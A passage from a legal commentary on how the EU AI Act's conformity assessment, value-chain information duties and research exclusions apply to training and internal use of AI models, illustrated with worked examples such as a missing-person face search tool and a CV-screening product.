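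Point 4.6 is the strongest connection between conformity assessment and training in the Act. Disclosures like those that allowed ChatGPT to return to Italy would not be enough to satisfy it.

However, the rule applies only when a system fails the data requirements, so a poor training method matters only if it leads to a breach of some other requirement. Annex VII also leaves open how much training the provider has to repeat, which matters mainly for large models. Further training a large model on corrected data might cost a small fraction of training it from the beginning, but might not remove what it learned from the faulty data. Presumably the provider has to do as much retraining as the system needs to meet Article 10, and the notified body decides at the next application whether it has done enough.

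Annex VI, which covers self-assessment, has no matching rule. A provider that finds its own data inadequate cannot lawfully declare conformity, but no outside body records the reasons or checks the retrained system. A notified body's refusal does not oblige the provider to retrain either, since the provider can abandon the product or sell it only outside the EU.

If the provider retrains a certified system after release in a way that could affect compliance, the notified body decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) requires no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

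### A condition of release

These procedures predate the AI Act. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) sets out standard assessment procedures, called modules, that EU legislators choose from when they write a product law. The modules run from A to H, and several cover much more than the finished product.

Module A covers both design and production, and the manufacturer itself ensures that the product complies, according to NSAI, the Irish standards authority. In Module B, a notified body examines the design of a product type, and another module then covers production. In Module D, a notified body approves and monitors the factory's quality system. Module H extends that approval to design, manufacture, final inspection and testing, according to the English text of the procedure, *Module H*, on nlfnorm.cz. Under Module H1, the notified body also examines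 whether the technical design is adequate, according to the same site's *Module H1*.

Annex VI resembles Module A, and Annex VII resembles H1, so it is not unusual in EU product law for an assessor to examine how a company develops its product. This counts against the criticism that any examination of training is foreign to conformity assessment.

Training's counterpart in a factory is less obvious. "Production" in the modules largely means making many copies that match an approved design. Since copying a trained model is trivial, training could be classed as design, in which case the modules on factory production would have little to offer. But training is closer to manufacturing, because developers set up a process that produces the model's parameters instead of designing them as an engineer designs a hinge. In particular, it resembles manufacturing where inspecting the result reveals only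 part of what matters. A maker of sterile syringes can't open every packet to test it, so it has to show that its sterilisation process works. The same reasoning supports checks on training data and procedures, because no set of tests can try every input that a model will meet.

The duty to carry out a conformity assessment arises at release. Under the 2008 Decision, manufacturers placing products on the market must ensure that the products *have been* designed and manufactured in accordance with the requirements, and the CE mark goes on before the product reaches the market. The AI Act follows this pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) includes a check on whether high-quality data sets "were" used for training. A company that trains a model without any assessment and never releases a system has not breached the duty. EU medicines law, by contrast,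 requires an authorisation to manufacture medicines at all.

A company that plans to sell a high-risk system has good reason to prepare for the conformity assessment before it trains the model, although nobody will stop it from training unprepared. It cannot follow a data-management procedure retrospectively, and if it kept no record of where its data came from, it may be unable to reconstruct one.

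### An example: searching for missing people

Take a company that sells software to railway operators for finding missing people. An operator uploads a photograph of the missing person, and the software searches recorded station footage for the same face. The company trained its own face recognition model on several million photographs. National law permits this use, and the company plans to launch in January 2028.

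The software performs remote biometric identification because it identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces with a reference database. It therefore falls under the biometrics area of Annex III. If no harmonised standards or common specifications for Articles 9 to 15 exist by then, the company needs a notified body. If the software were for the police, a market surveillance authority would take the notified body's place.

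The company starts with the system's intended purpose, which is to find missing people of any age in recorded footage from station cameras. This purpose is specific enough for the company to work out what its data must represent. The company documents where the photographs came from and why they were taken, and it measures errors by age, sex and ethnic origin, using Article 4a for the sensitive labels. It describes the training method and computing resources in the technical file. It also builds in the special safeguards for this kind of system. The logs must record each period of use, the reference database and the footage that produced a match, and the operator may not normally act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it.

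The notified body reviews the company's procedures and the file, then obtains remote access to the training data. It finds that only 1 per cent of the photographs show children under 12. Because the company's tests included few children, the notified body runs its own and finds five times as many false matches for children as for adults. It can now reach a decision, so it has no ground for demanding the model's parameters.

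What the company must do depends on how the notified body classifies the fault. If it treats the false matches purely as a problem of accuracy under Article 15, the company might solve it by requiring a closer match before the software reports a child. If it finds that the data were not sufficiently representative under Article 10, the company has to retrain. The second finding seems hard to avoid, because the software searches for missing children and children make up 1 per cent of the data set.

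The company adds suitable photographs, retrains the model and applies again. This time it receives the certificate, signs the declaration, attaches the CE mark, registers the system and starts selling.

The company might have tried a cheaper solution by restricting the software to adults, for whom the same photographs might have been representative enough. Read strictly, point 4.6 would still require retraining, because it makes no exception for a provider that narrows the system's purpose. But that would be a strange requirement if the data were adequate for the product the company now wanted to sell, so a notified body might reasonably treat the adult version as a different system.

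### A model with no fixed purpose

The example works because everyone knows what the software is for. An assessor could apply some parts of the procedure almost unchanged to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The assessor could check whether the developer has a quality management system and follows it, whether the file truthfully describes the data, training methods and computing resources, and how the developer protects its data and parameters against tampering. Audits at the developer's premises would also make sense. These checks don't require a list of uses, and they cover most of the Act's requirements on the training process apart from data quality.

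The criteria for the data are harder to apply. An assessor can ask whether a set of photographs represents the people who pass through railway stations, but it cannot say what a frontier model's training text should represent, because the model's users may want anything from poetry to tax advice. It is even stranger to require that text to be free of errors, since a developer may want to include novels, outdated textbooks and political arguments so that the model can discuss them. If an assessor refused the model because of its data, the developer would have to repeat expensive training without knowing which data would be good enough.

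Accuracy raises the same difficulty. A model may translate well and calculate badly, so no single error rate covers both. Human oversight under Article 14 also depends on the setting, because a doctor checking a diagnosis needs different controls from an editor checking a summary. Under the Commission's draft reading, the intended purpose of an all-purpose assistant includes the high-risk uses that the provider has not excluded. This would provide criteria for assessing the system, but there would be a separate set for each use, and the assessor would have to apply them all.

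Article 9's risk management rules only partly suit a bare model, because they cover risks in intended use, which a bare model does not have. Providers could still follow its method of setting thresholds in advance and testing against them if somebody specified the dangers to test for, such as help with making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Articles 9 to 15 do not list such dangers, although the Act's separate duties for models with systemic risk come closer to doing so.

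Standards might eventually fill some of these gaps, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead refers developers to a code of practice, and following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

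## Can the assessment reach a model that another company trained?

A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model has to put the whole system through the conformity assessment, including the model. The model's developer holds most of the evidence about training but has different duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent built on a third party's general-purpose model creates two regulated objects, each with its own rules. The same applies to any high-risk system that contains a licensed model. The Act connects the two companies through duties to share information, and the Digital Omnibus rewrote some of these duties in 2026.

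### Taking over someone else's system

Article 25(2) applies when a customer becomes the provider of an existing AI system, for instance by giving an ordinary office assistant a high-risk purpose. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other assistance that the new provider needs, particularly for the conformity assessment. The 2024 text left it at that. The amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, adds that this help includes, where relevant:

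- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The reference to Article 16 is broad, because that article makes the provider responsible for meeting all the requirements for high-risk systems. But the list doesn't mention training data, and the original provider can dispute what counts as "relevant" or "targeted". Article 25(5) also protects the original provider's trade secrets and intellectual property.

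None of these duties apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A staffing agency that turns an office assistant into a recruitment tool against its maker's stated wishes therefore has to assess the tool without any right to help under Article 25(2). Besides removing the maker's duty to help, excluding high-risk uses can keep the assistant out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines. It is unclear whether one sentence in the terms of service would be specific enough to remove the duty to help.

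### Licensing a model

A software firm that licenses a bare model can't use Article 25(2), which deals with systems. It has to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify in a written agreement, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

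The Omnibus removed doubt about whether the list of things a supplier might provide includes models, by adding "AI model" to the existing AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. One could already have argued that a model was a component. The explanatory passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* also lists model training, retraining, testing and evaluation among the purposes for which providers use other companies' products and services.

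The copy of the Omnibus hosted by the Future of Life Institute adds breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) by "providers and operators" to the infringements in Article 99(4), which carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The developer of a general-purpose model is a provider under the Act's definition, so the fines can apply to it. A company that only sells labelled data is probably neither a provider nor an operator, so they may not apply to it.

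Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) has no opt-out for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that regulators should treat Article 25(4) as if it had one. Under his proposal, the duty would apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system, and a supplier could exclude high-risk use in its terms. The exclusion would not protect a supplier that marketed its product for high-risk uses, or that knew of such a use and had accepted it. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that these members bear no responsibility for the contents, but large suppliers would benefit from the proposal.

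The text gives him little support. The legislators amended both paragraphs in 2026 and kept an opt-out in only one of them, so the omission is hard to treat as an oversight. Some limit does seem necessary, though. An AI agent may query a search engine or another web service while it is running, and the company behind that service can hardly sign an agreement with a provider it has never heard of. This is a good reason to exempt incidental web services, but a much weaker one to exempt the developer of the model that produces the system's decisions.

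There may also be other companies between the developer and the high-risk provider. A software firm may get the model from a cloud company, or build on a product such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models. Article 25(4) refers only to agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, which suggests that the firm should deal with each of them directly. Schnurr considers this unworkable in long chains and would have each supplier collect the information from its own supplier. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely covers those earlier exchanges, so they would depend on private contracts. The software firm would then get poor information if the cloud company had negotiated a bad contract with the developer.

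Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence from the written agreement it otherwise requires, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that lets anyone download such a model still needs a written agreement with a company that builds a high-risk system on it, even if that company never contacted the developer. Standard terms attached to the download might be enough. The AI Office can publish voluntary template terms for these agreements, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has not yet done so.

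### The documentation owed to every customer

Article 53(1)(b) provides a more basic right to documentation. The provider of a general-purpose model must give it to companies that intend to integrate the model into their systems, whether or not those systems are high-risk. This duty has applied since August 2025, whereas the duties in Article 25 take effect at the same time as the rest of the high-risk rules.

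The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the tasks the model is meant to perform, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, and the technical means needed to integrate it. The developer also has to state the type and provenance of the training data and how it curated them.

Developers must keep a fuller file under Annex XI, but only for the AI Office and national authorities. That file also covers the main characteristics of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and its methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Article 10, which sets the Act's data rules for high-risk systems, covers similar subjects. A software firm that must comply with Article 10 therefore has no automatic right to the most useful part of the file.

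Punzi and colleagues conclude that the information gap largely persists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models provides a documentation form, but the form mostly follows the two annexes, and the code is voluntary. Their criticism is fair with respect to Annex XII, but Article 53(1)(b) also requires the documentation to enable system providers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own obligations. Since Annex XII is only a minimum, a software firm could argue that it is entitled to any further information it needs to comply. The developer could reply that the same provision protects its trade secrets.

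The exemptions for open-source models differ between Articles 53(2) and 25(4). Under Article 53(2), a developer that publishes a model's parameters and other key information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to supply the Annex XII documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. But the developer still has to negotiate individual written agreements under Article 25(4).

### When the information is too thin for Article 10

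Article 10(1) of the Act applies the full data criteria to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models", while Article 10(6) applies them only to the testing data for all other systems. A software firm that licenses a finished model and only writes instructions for it hasn't trained anything, but the Act leaves open whether Article 10(6) covers its system. How much the firm needs to know about the model's training depends on the answer.

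On a narrow reading, the conformity assessment stops at the licensed model as far as data quality is concerned. Punzi and colleagues appear to take this view in their compliance checklist for recruitment systems, where they assume that the provider licenses a model and does not train it further. Their sample questions on Article 10 cover how the provider chose, collected and labelled its testing data, but not the data used to train the model.

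On a wide reading of Article 10(1), a system uses training techniques if it contains a trained model, whichever company trained it. Schnurr seems to assume this reading when he suggests that suppliers provide information on the training, validation and testing data behind their models. The wide reading fits the text better, because Article 10(1) describes the system without specifying which company trained the model. It also prevents a company from avoiding most of Article 10 by having another company train the model.

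But the wide reading is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the model has no fixed purpose to judge its data by. Few software firms will learn enough about those data to try. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25. Those guidelines would be the natural place to choose between the two readings.

If the wide reading is correct and the developer has supplied only the Annex XII minimum, the firm can ask for more under its agreement with the developer. According to Schnurr, a request is legitimate if the provider needs the information for a specific obligation, and the case for it is stronger the more the supplier's product affects the system's risks. A model that scores job applicants affects those risks a great deal. The firm can also complain to the AI Office as a downstream provider under Article 89.

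If the developer objects that its records are secret, an independent expert could examine them and report to the firm without passing them on. Schnurr thinks the two companies could arrange this by contract. He also discusses sending the information to a regulator instead of the firm, but Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for this, because that provision concerns help to the provider.

The firm can test the finished system without anyone's permission. Tests may reveal that the system treats some groups worse than others, and the firm may be able to correct this. But tests can't show where the training data came from or whether the developer checked the data for bias.

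The firm could also train the licensed model further on well-documented data. Article 10(3) allows data sets to meet the quality criteria in combination, so good data for the intended use might make up for weaknesses in the general data. However, the firm would then clearly be using training techniques and could no longer rely on Article 10(6). Schnurr adds that a customer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of the resulting model and take on a provider's duties.

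If none of this works, the firm can't lawfully declare that the system conforms, so it has to find another model or give up the product. A notified body would not solve the problem, because its powers of access apply to the firm that requests the assessment, and the firm can't provide data sets it has never had. The notified body can refuse a certificate, but it can't make the developer retrain the model.

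Under Article 75(3), a national authority investigating a high-risk system after release can ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the underlying general-purpose model if it can't finish the investigation without that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The system's provider has no such right when it prepares the conformity assessment.

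### When one company makes both

The problem of access disappears if the developer of the model also sells the high-risk system. It then has the duties for both the model and the system. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office's exclusive competence usually covers the system too, even if another company in the same group developed it. There are exceptions for:

- systems related to products under Annex I;
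- critical infrastructure, which is point 2 of Annex III;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice under point 8 of Annex III.

The AI Office is also competent for AI systems that form part of an online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who developed the model.

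If Article 43 requires a third party to assess one of these systems before release, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment, which it carries out through a notified body. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly, but apparently no longer chooses it, which could make the body a little more independent of the provider.

Comparing the exceptions with Article 43 shows that the AI Office has only a small role in checking frontier developers' products, though the provision seems to give it a large one. The table covers systems that a company sells based on its own general-purpose model, except those provided by public authorities and financial institutions.

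| Type of system | Supervisor | Assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, education or access to essential services | AI Office | By the company itself |
| Biometrics | AI Office | By a notified body on the Commission's behalf, or by the company itself if it has fully applied the standards |
| Critical infrastructure or the administration of justice | National authority | By the company itself |
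| Medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I | National authority | Under the product law |

Biometrics is the only area with both supervision by the AI Office and an outside assessment. The new list of fields for notified bodies in Annex XIV confirms this, since its Annex III part contains only remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Many biometric systems use specialised models that aren't general-purpose, so they fall outside the rule on companies that make both the model and the system. A voice assistant that a frontier developer sells to call centres for detecting callers' emotions is a more likely candidate. Article 75(1e) covers no systems until the Annex III rules start to apply in December 2027.

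The very large platforms might add a few more. As drafted, the four exceptions apply only to systems built on a company's own model. A symptom checker that counts as a medical device and forms part of a very large search engine could therefore come under the AI Office, including for its conformity assessment. The legislators probably did not intend this, since they left medical products to national authorities elsewhere in the same paragraph.

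The AI Office can learn more about training through its ordinary supervision. Article 75a gives it the powers of a national market surveillance authority, which include access to training data. It can order a company to preserve data and documents, appoint outside experts, and inspect business premises in the EU. It may use this information only for the purposes of the Act, but those purposes presumably include supervising the developer's model under Chapter V. These powers are for investigating a suspected breach or monitoring compliance, and they don't require anyone to examine the training before the system goes on sale.

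### An example: screening job applications

Suppose a software firm in Vienna plans to launch a CV-screening product in January 2028. The firm licenses a frontier model through an API and doesn't train it further. The product extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and produces a shortlist for a recruiter to choose from. This is a high-risk use, and the firm carries out the assessment itself.

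The firm could use the checklist that Punzi and colleagues developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV down into 94 items and 488 questions, though the researchers have yet to evaluate it in user studies. One question is whether the provider can see the whole process that leads to a score, including the parts that other companies' components perform. With a closed model, the firm would have to answer no, but it can offer the developer's documentation and its own test results.

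The developer's Annex XII documentation describes the training data as filtered web pages, licensed books and computer code. In the written agreement, the developer promises to report known failure modes, provide access for testing and announce new versions in advance. It refuses to share its internal studies of bias in the data, which it regards as a trade secret.

The firm therefore runs its own tests. It takes 2,000 CVs, changes one detail at a time and compares the scores. Applicants who have taken a year out of work score noticeably lower, which affects women more than men. The firm tells the model to ignore such breaks and tests it again, and most of the difference disappears. The results are useful evidence for the requirements on risk management and accuracy.

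Whether the firm can show that it meets Article 10 depends on which of the two readings applies. On the narrow reading, it has to show that its 2,000 CVs suit the occupations and countries where employers will use the product, and it can. On the wide reading, it also has to account for the web pages and books, and it has too little information to do that. No outside body reviews the file before release, so the firm chooses the reading itself. It chooses the narrow one and signs the declaration, at the risk that an authority will later disagree.

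Six months after the launch, the developer replaces the model with a new version and the scores change. If the change affects compliance and the firm didn't plan for it in its first assessment, the firm may need a new assessment. A well-advised firm would have secured the right to keep using the old version while it tested the new one. The developer, which has updated the model for thousands of customers, has no conformity assessment to repeat.

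If the developer sells an identical product under its own name, it still assesses itself, because recruitment systems never require a notified body. Article 75(1e) therefore doesn't apply, but the AI Office replaces the Austrian authority as supervisor. The developer already has its bias studies and training records, and it can retrain the model if they reveal a fault.

The developer also has to satisfy more of Article 10. Because it trained the model itself, it cannot claim that the system was developed without training, so its training data have to be suitable for recruitment. On the narrow reading, the Vienna firm could sell the same product with the same model and answer only for its testing data. The developer might try to get the same advantage by selling the product through a subsidiary that had trained nothing. It is hard to see why the rules on data should depend on which company's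 name is on the product, which is another reason to prefer the wide reading.

If the developer concluded that its training data did not meet Article 10, it could not lawfully release its own screening product, but it could still license the unchanged model to the firm in Vienna.

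## Does the Act apply while a model is still in training or used only in-house?

A developer may train a model for months before any customer can use it, and may then keep it for its own staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in May 2026 that the best models inside AI companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Pistillo (2025) cites this estimate in the latest version of *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on whether the Act covers internal models.

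### Three exclusions for research and development

The best textual argument against applying the Act to the making of a model combines three provisions. Article 2(8) excludes all research, testing and development on systems and models before release, which plainly includes training. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. So an unfinished model is not yet a general-purpose model in law, and the Act does not regulate the work on it. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged, although the legislators could have narrowed them.

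The research exception in Article 2(6) helps commercial developers least. It requires that the "sole purpose" of the system or model be scientific research and development, and recital 25 adds that any other system that may be used for research remains subject to the Act. A frontier model that its maker also intends to sell has more than one purpose. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, also read the exception narrowly. Wernick and Meding point out that it covers putting a system or model into service but not placing it on the market. A university that uploads its model to a public platform, even free of charge, may be placing it on the market and could then lose the exception.

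The Act does not define scientific research, though recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented. By analogy, scientific research on AI would include training a small model to misbehave in order to study the fault, but not finding ways to use chips more efficiently.

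He admits the analogy has weaknesses. The Large Hadron Collider is both scientific and enormous, "scientific research" in EU data protection law is broad enough to include privately funded work, and a general finding about how models learn may end up in the next product. He also leaves open whether a system built only for research would qualify if it contained a general model. These difficulties matter for a company's research unit, but a developer whose research also serves its products will fail the "sole purpose" requirement in most cases.

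Article 2(8) also excludes commercial development from the Act, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A firm that pilots an unfinished hiring tool on real applicants therefore cannot rely on it. Article 3(57) defines such a test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The test does not count as release if the provider meets the Act's conditions, which for Annex III systems include a testing plan approved by an authority. The provider can then run the pilot before completing a conformity assessment. Ordinary training remains excluded, because the developer is adjusting a model on its own computers and nobody yet uses a system for its intended purpose.

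### Does release open the earlier training to review?

The words "prior to" in Article 2(8) can be read in two ways. They could identify the excluded activities by date, so that training done before release stays outside the Act permanently and an assessor may examine only the finished product. Or they could limit how long the exclusion lasts, so that the developer does not have to comply while it trains the model but must account for the training if it wants to release a high-risk system.

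| Provision | What it contributes | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) | Excludes "any" development activity before release | The first on its face, though the wording allows both |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for development out of the definition until they reach the market | The first, for models only |
| Article 1(2) | Lists rules on release and use, but none on development | The first, weakly |
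| Recital 25 | Preserves the duty to comply when a system resulting from the research is released | The second |
| Articles 9, 10 and 17 | Require tests during development, suitable training data and development procedures | The second |
| Annex VII, point 4.6 | Requires retraining if the data fail | The second |

Recital 25, which matters most for the grammar, states that for product-oriented research the Act's provisions "should also not apply prior to" release. Here "prior to" clearly describes when the provisions apply, as the second reading requires. A recital cannot override an article, as the Court of Justice has repeatedly held, but it can help interpret an ambiguous one.

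The first reading would also cancel duties that the Act imposes before release. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release, and the conformity assessment takes place before release too. If Article 2(8) permanently excluded all earlier testing and development, nobody could enforce these duties or the criteria for training data in Article 10. The second reading is therefore much better for high-risk systems. Similarly, Wernick and Meding interpret the exclusion as giving companies relative freedom to experiment provided that the eventual product complies, which they say means that in practice companies have to start planning for compliance during research and development.

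For general-purpose models, the first reading has slightly more support because of Article 3(63). But the provider's duty to document training under Article 53 would make little sense unless the training could be reviewed once the model is released. Under Recital 97, a developer that places a model on the market after its research must also still comply. Developers of the most capable models have some duties even before release.

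The second reading still leaves much of training unexamined. If a company abandons a model or never builds it into a high-risk system, no conformity assessment ever covers how the company trained it. Pistillo adds that it is unclear whether Article 2(8) covers planning experiments, the main training run, later adjustments, or all three. All three seem to count as development.

But the exclusion may end earlier than developers expect. The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider markets a later version under a new name. Once the first version is on the market, any further training happens after the model's release, so the wording of Article 2(8) no longer seems to cover it. The Commission adopted this view to settle the duties of model providers and did not apply it to Article 2(8), so a developer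 could dispute the inference.

### Putting a system into service for one's own use

Laws in California and New York expressly mention a developer's internal use of its models. Kwon and Casper report that both states require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of such use and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. The EU Act has no equally direct provision, so the argument for covering internal use must start from the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

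Pistillo argues that a developer puts an AI system into service when it opens the system to its own staff in the EU. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that put systems into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws equate it with making something available, and the definition of an AI system does not require users outside the company. Wernick and Meding reach the same result for systems that research institutions develop for themselves, relying on the Commission's general guide to product rules. The argument is convincing because the words "own use" would otherwise have no function.

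The definition covers only use in the EU. A system that a foreign company supplies to its engineers in Dublin is in use in the EU, even if the servers are in Texas. If only staff in Texas use it, the company has not put it into service in the EU, though the Act may still apply to the company. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the EU, and Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used there. But the duty to carry out a conformity assessment depends on release, so a company can be within the Act's scope without clearly having to carry one out.

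Identifying the intended purpose of an in-house system poses a different problem. The company does not advertise the system, so an authority would have to rely on the instructions to staff and the technical documentation. Pistillo suggests that internal deployment can itself be the intended purpose. That may be enough to bring a system within the Act, but it does not help to classify the system, because "for internal use" does not specify a task. A company that gave its staff a general assistant without describing any task could argue that the assistant has no high-risk purpose. The argument would fail if managers had instructed staff in writing to use the assistant to assess colleagues.

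A customer's purchase has a date, but it may also be unclear when a company first uses its own system. Kwon and Casper observe that an internal system may move gradually from experiment to routine reliance, with no single moment of deployment. For a high-risk tool, the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends at first use, and the company must have finished its assessment by then. Kwon and Casper also note that internal systems can change continuously and split into variants for different teams. Some of these changes could amount to a substantial modification and require a new assessment, but the company itself would be the first to judge whether they do.

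### The model inside an in-house system

A further difficulty is that the Act applies to the provider of a general-purpose model only when the provider places the model on the market. Pistillo offers two ways around this.

One way to bring in-house use under the Act is to interpret "placing on the market" broadly. The definition covers supply for use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", and an EU law on deforestation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But if using a model in-house places it on the market, little difference remains between the Act's two forms of release. Pistillo acknowledges this and prefers the other route.

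That route relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers usually have to connect a model to tools, data and an interface before staff can do much with it, so most useful in-house models would qualify. Kwon and Casper make the same argument. Pistillo adds that it would otherwise be odd for the Act to cover in-house systems built on simple models but not those built on the most capable ones. He also cites a reply from another commentary, that the legislators gave model providers a lighter version of the duties for systems, so a gap might be consistent with their approach. However, the choice of lighter duties is only weak support for having none.

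The harder objection comes from the same recital, which exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. For an ordinary model, this exemption excludes much of what the rule on integration would otherwise cover. Pistillo quotes the exemption in a footnote but does not test his argument against it.

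Recital 97 says that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, because of the harm they could do. Taken alone, this proviso would cover a frontier model that its developer never releases. But a model can have systemic risk in the Act's sense only if it is a general-purpose model, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for development before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that the proviso never applies to its unreleased model. The counterargument is that a model in daily use in a system is no longer merely under development, and recital 97 treats it as already on the market. The recital also limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, though the word "sole" does not appear in Article 3(63).

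The European Commission takes a middle position in its answers to frequent questions, where internal use counts as placing a model on the market "at least" if it is essential for a product or service supplied to third parties in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. The words "at least" leave room for the systemic-risk proviso, which the answer does not mention. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same two grounds. The position rests on the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). These are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

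Even a developer that loses this whole argument would owe only a model provider's duties under Chapter V, not a conformity assessment.

### An unreleased model that writes code

Suppose a developer in California has finished training a model that it does not plan to sell. It builds the model into a coding agent that writes software for training the next model. If all the engineers work in California and the software stays there, the Act does not apply, because nobody in the EU uses the system or its output.

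When the developer then opens the agent to its engineers in Dublin, it puts a system into service for its own use in the EU. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not apply because, as Pistillo explains, it covers research *on* a system before release, not research done *with* a system already in use. The exception for science does not apply either, since the engineers are developing a commercial product. But programming is not one of the uses in Annex III, so the agent is not high-risk and needs no conformity assessment.

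The developer may still have duties for the model under Chapter V, though it would argue that writing training software is "development" under Article 3(63), which does not require the development to concern the same model. An authority would answer that the model is already in service and that, if it has systemic risk, recital 97 allows no exemption for internal use. The authority might add that an agent writing most of the code for a chat assistant sold in the EU is essential to providing that service.

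In a variation, the engineers in California run the agent and send its results to Dublin. Pistillo gives a similar example and concludes that Article 2(1)(c) could apply, because staff use the output in the EU. On a very broad reading, output would even include software that the agent helped write and the company later sold to Europeans. A court would probably hesitate to adopt that reading, since the Act would then reach a large share of the world's software.

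The internal use that Pistillo singles out as potentially concerning is using AI to speed up the development of more capable AI. This use would not require a conformity assessment under any reading of the research exclusions. The coding agent would fall outside the high-risk rules even if legislators deleted all three exclusions.

### An unreleased model that ranks staff

The same developer now plans to use the model to rank 300 employees at its Munich office for promotion. Annex III covers systems intended for promotion decisions and for evaluating workers' performance. Ranking people on personal data is profiling, which rules out the exceptions in Article 6(3). If the Munich personnel department starts using the system in January 2028, the company puts a high-risk system into service for its own use and must complete a self-assessment before the first ranking.

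Since the company trained the model itself, it has to show that the training data meet Article 10. Under Article 2(8), the Act did not apply while the company was training the model, but the training matters once the system is to be used to assess people in Munich, even though the company has sold nothing. Recital 97's exemption for internal processes does not apply because the rankings affect employees' rights, so the company also has a model provider's duties, whether or not the model poses systemic risk.

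If managers use the rankings to decide real promotions, that is ordinary use, even if the company calls it an experiment. If managers only compare the rankings with decisions they have already made, the company may be testing the system, but on real employees, so it would probably need to meet the conditions for real-world testing.

Kwon and Casper warn that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist or how companies use them. That is a serious problem for the coding agent, which affects nobody outside the engineering teams. It is less serious in the Munich case, because Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and an employee who suspects a breach can complain to an authority.

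The law is less clear if the personnel department moves to San Francisco, runs the system there and emails the list to Munich. The Act still applies to the company under Article 2(1)(c), because managers use the output in the EU. Whether the company owes a conformity assessment depends on whether this is "own use in the Union". On a strict reading it is not, because Article 3(11) refers to the use of the system, whereas Article 2(1)(c) refers separately to its output. The company would then never put the system into service in the EU, so it would have no deadline for an assessment. On a broader reading, a company uses a ranking system where it acts on the rankings. This stretches the definition a little, but it is probably the better reading. Otherwise a foreign company could avoid the assessment by moving its personnel department, even though the Act expressly covers providers whose systems'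 output is used in the EU.

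## What must developers of the most capable models already do during training?

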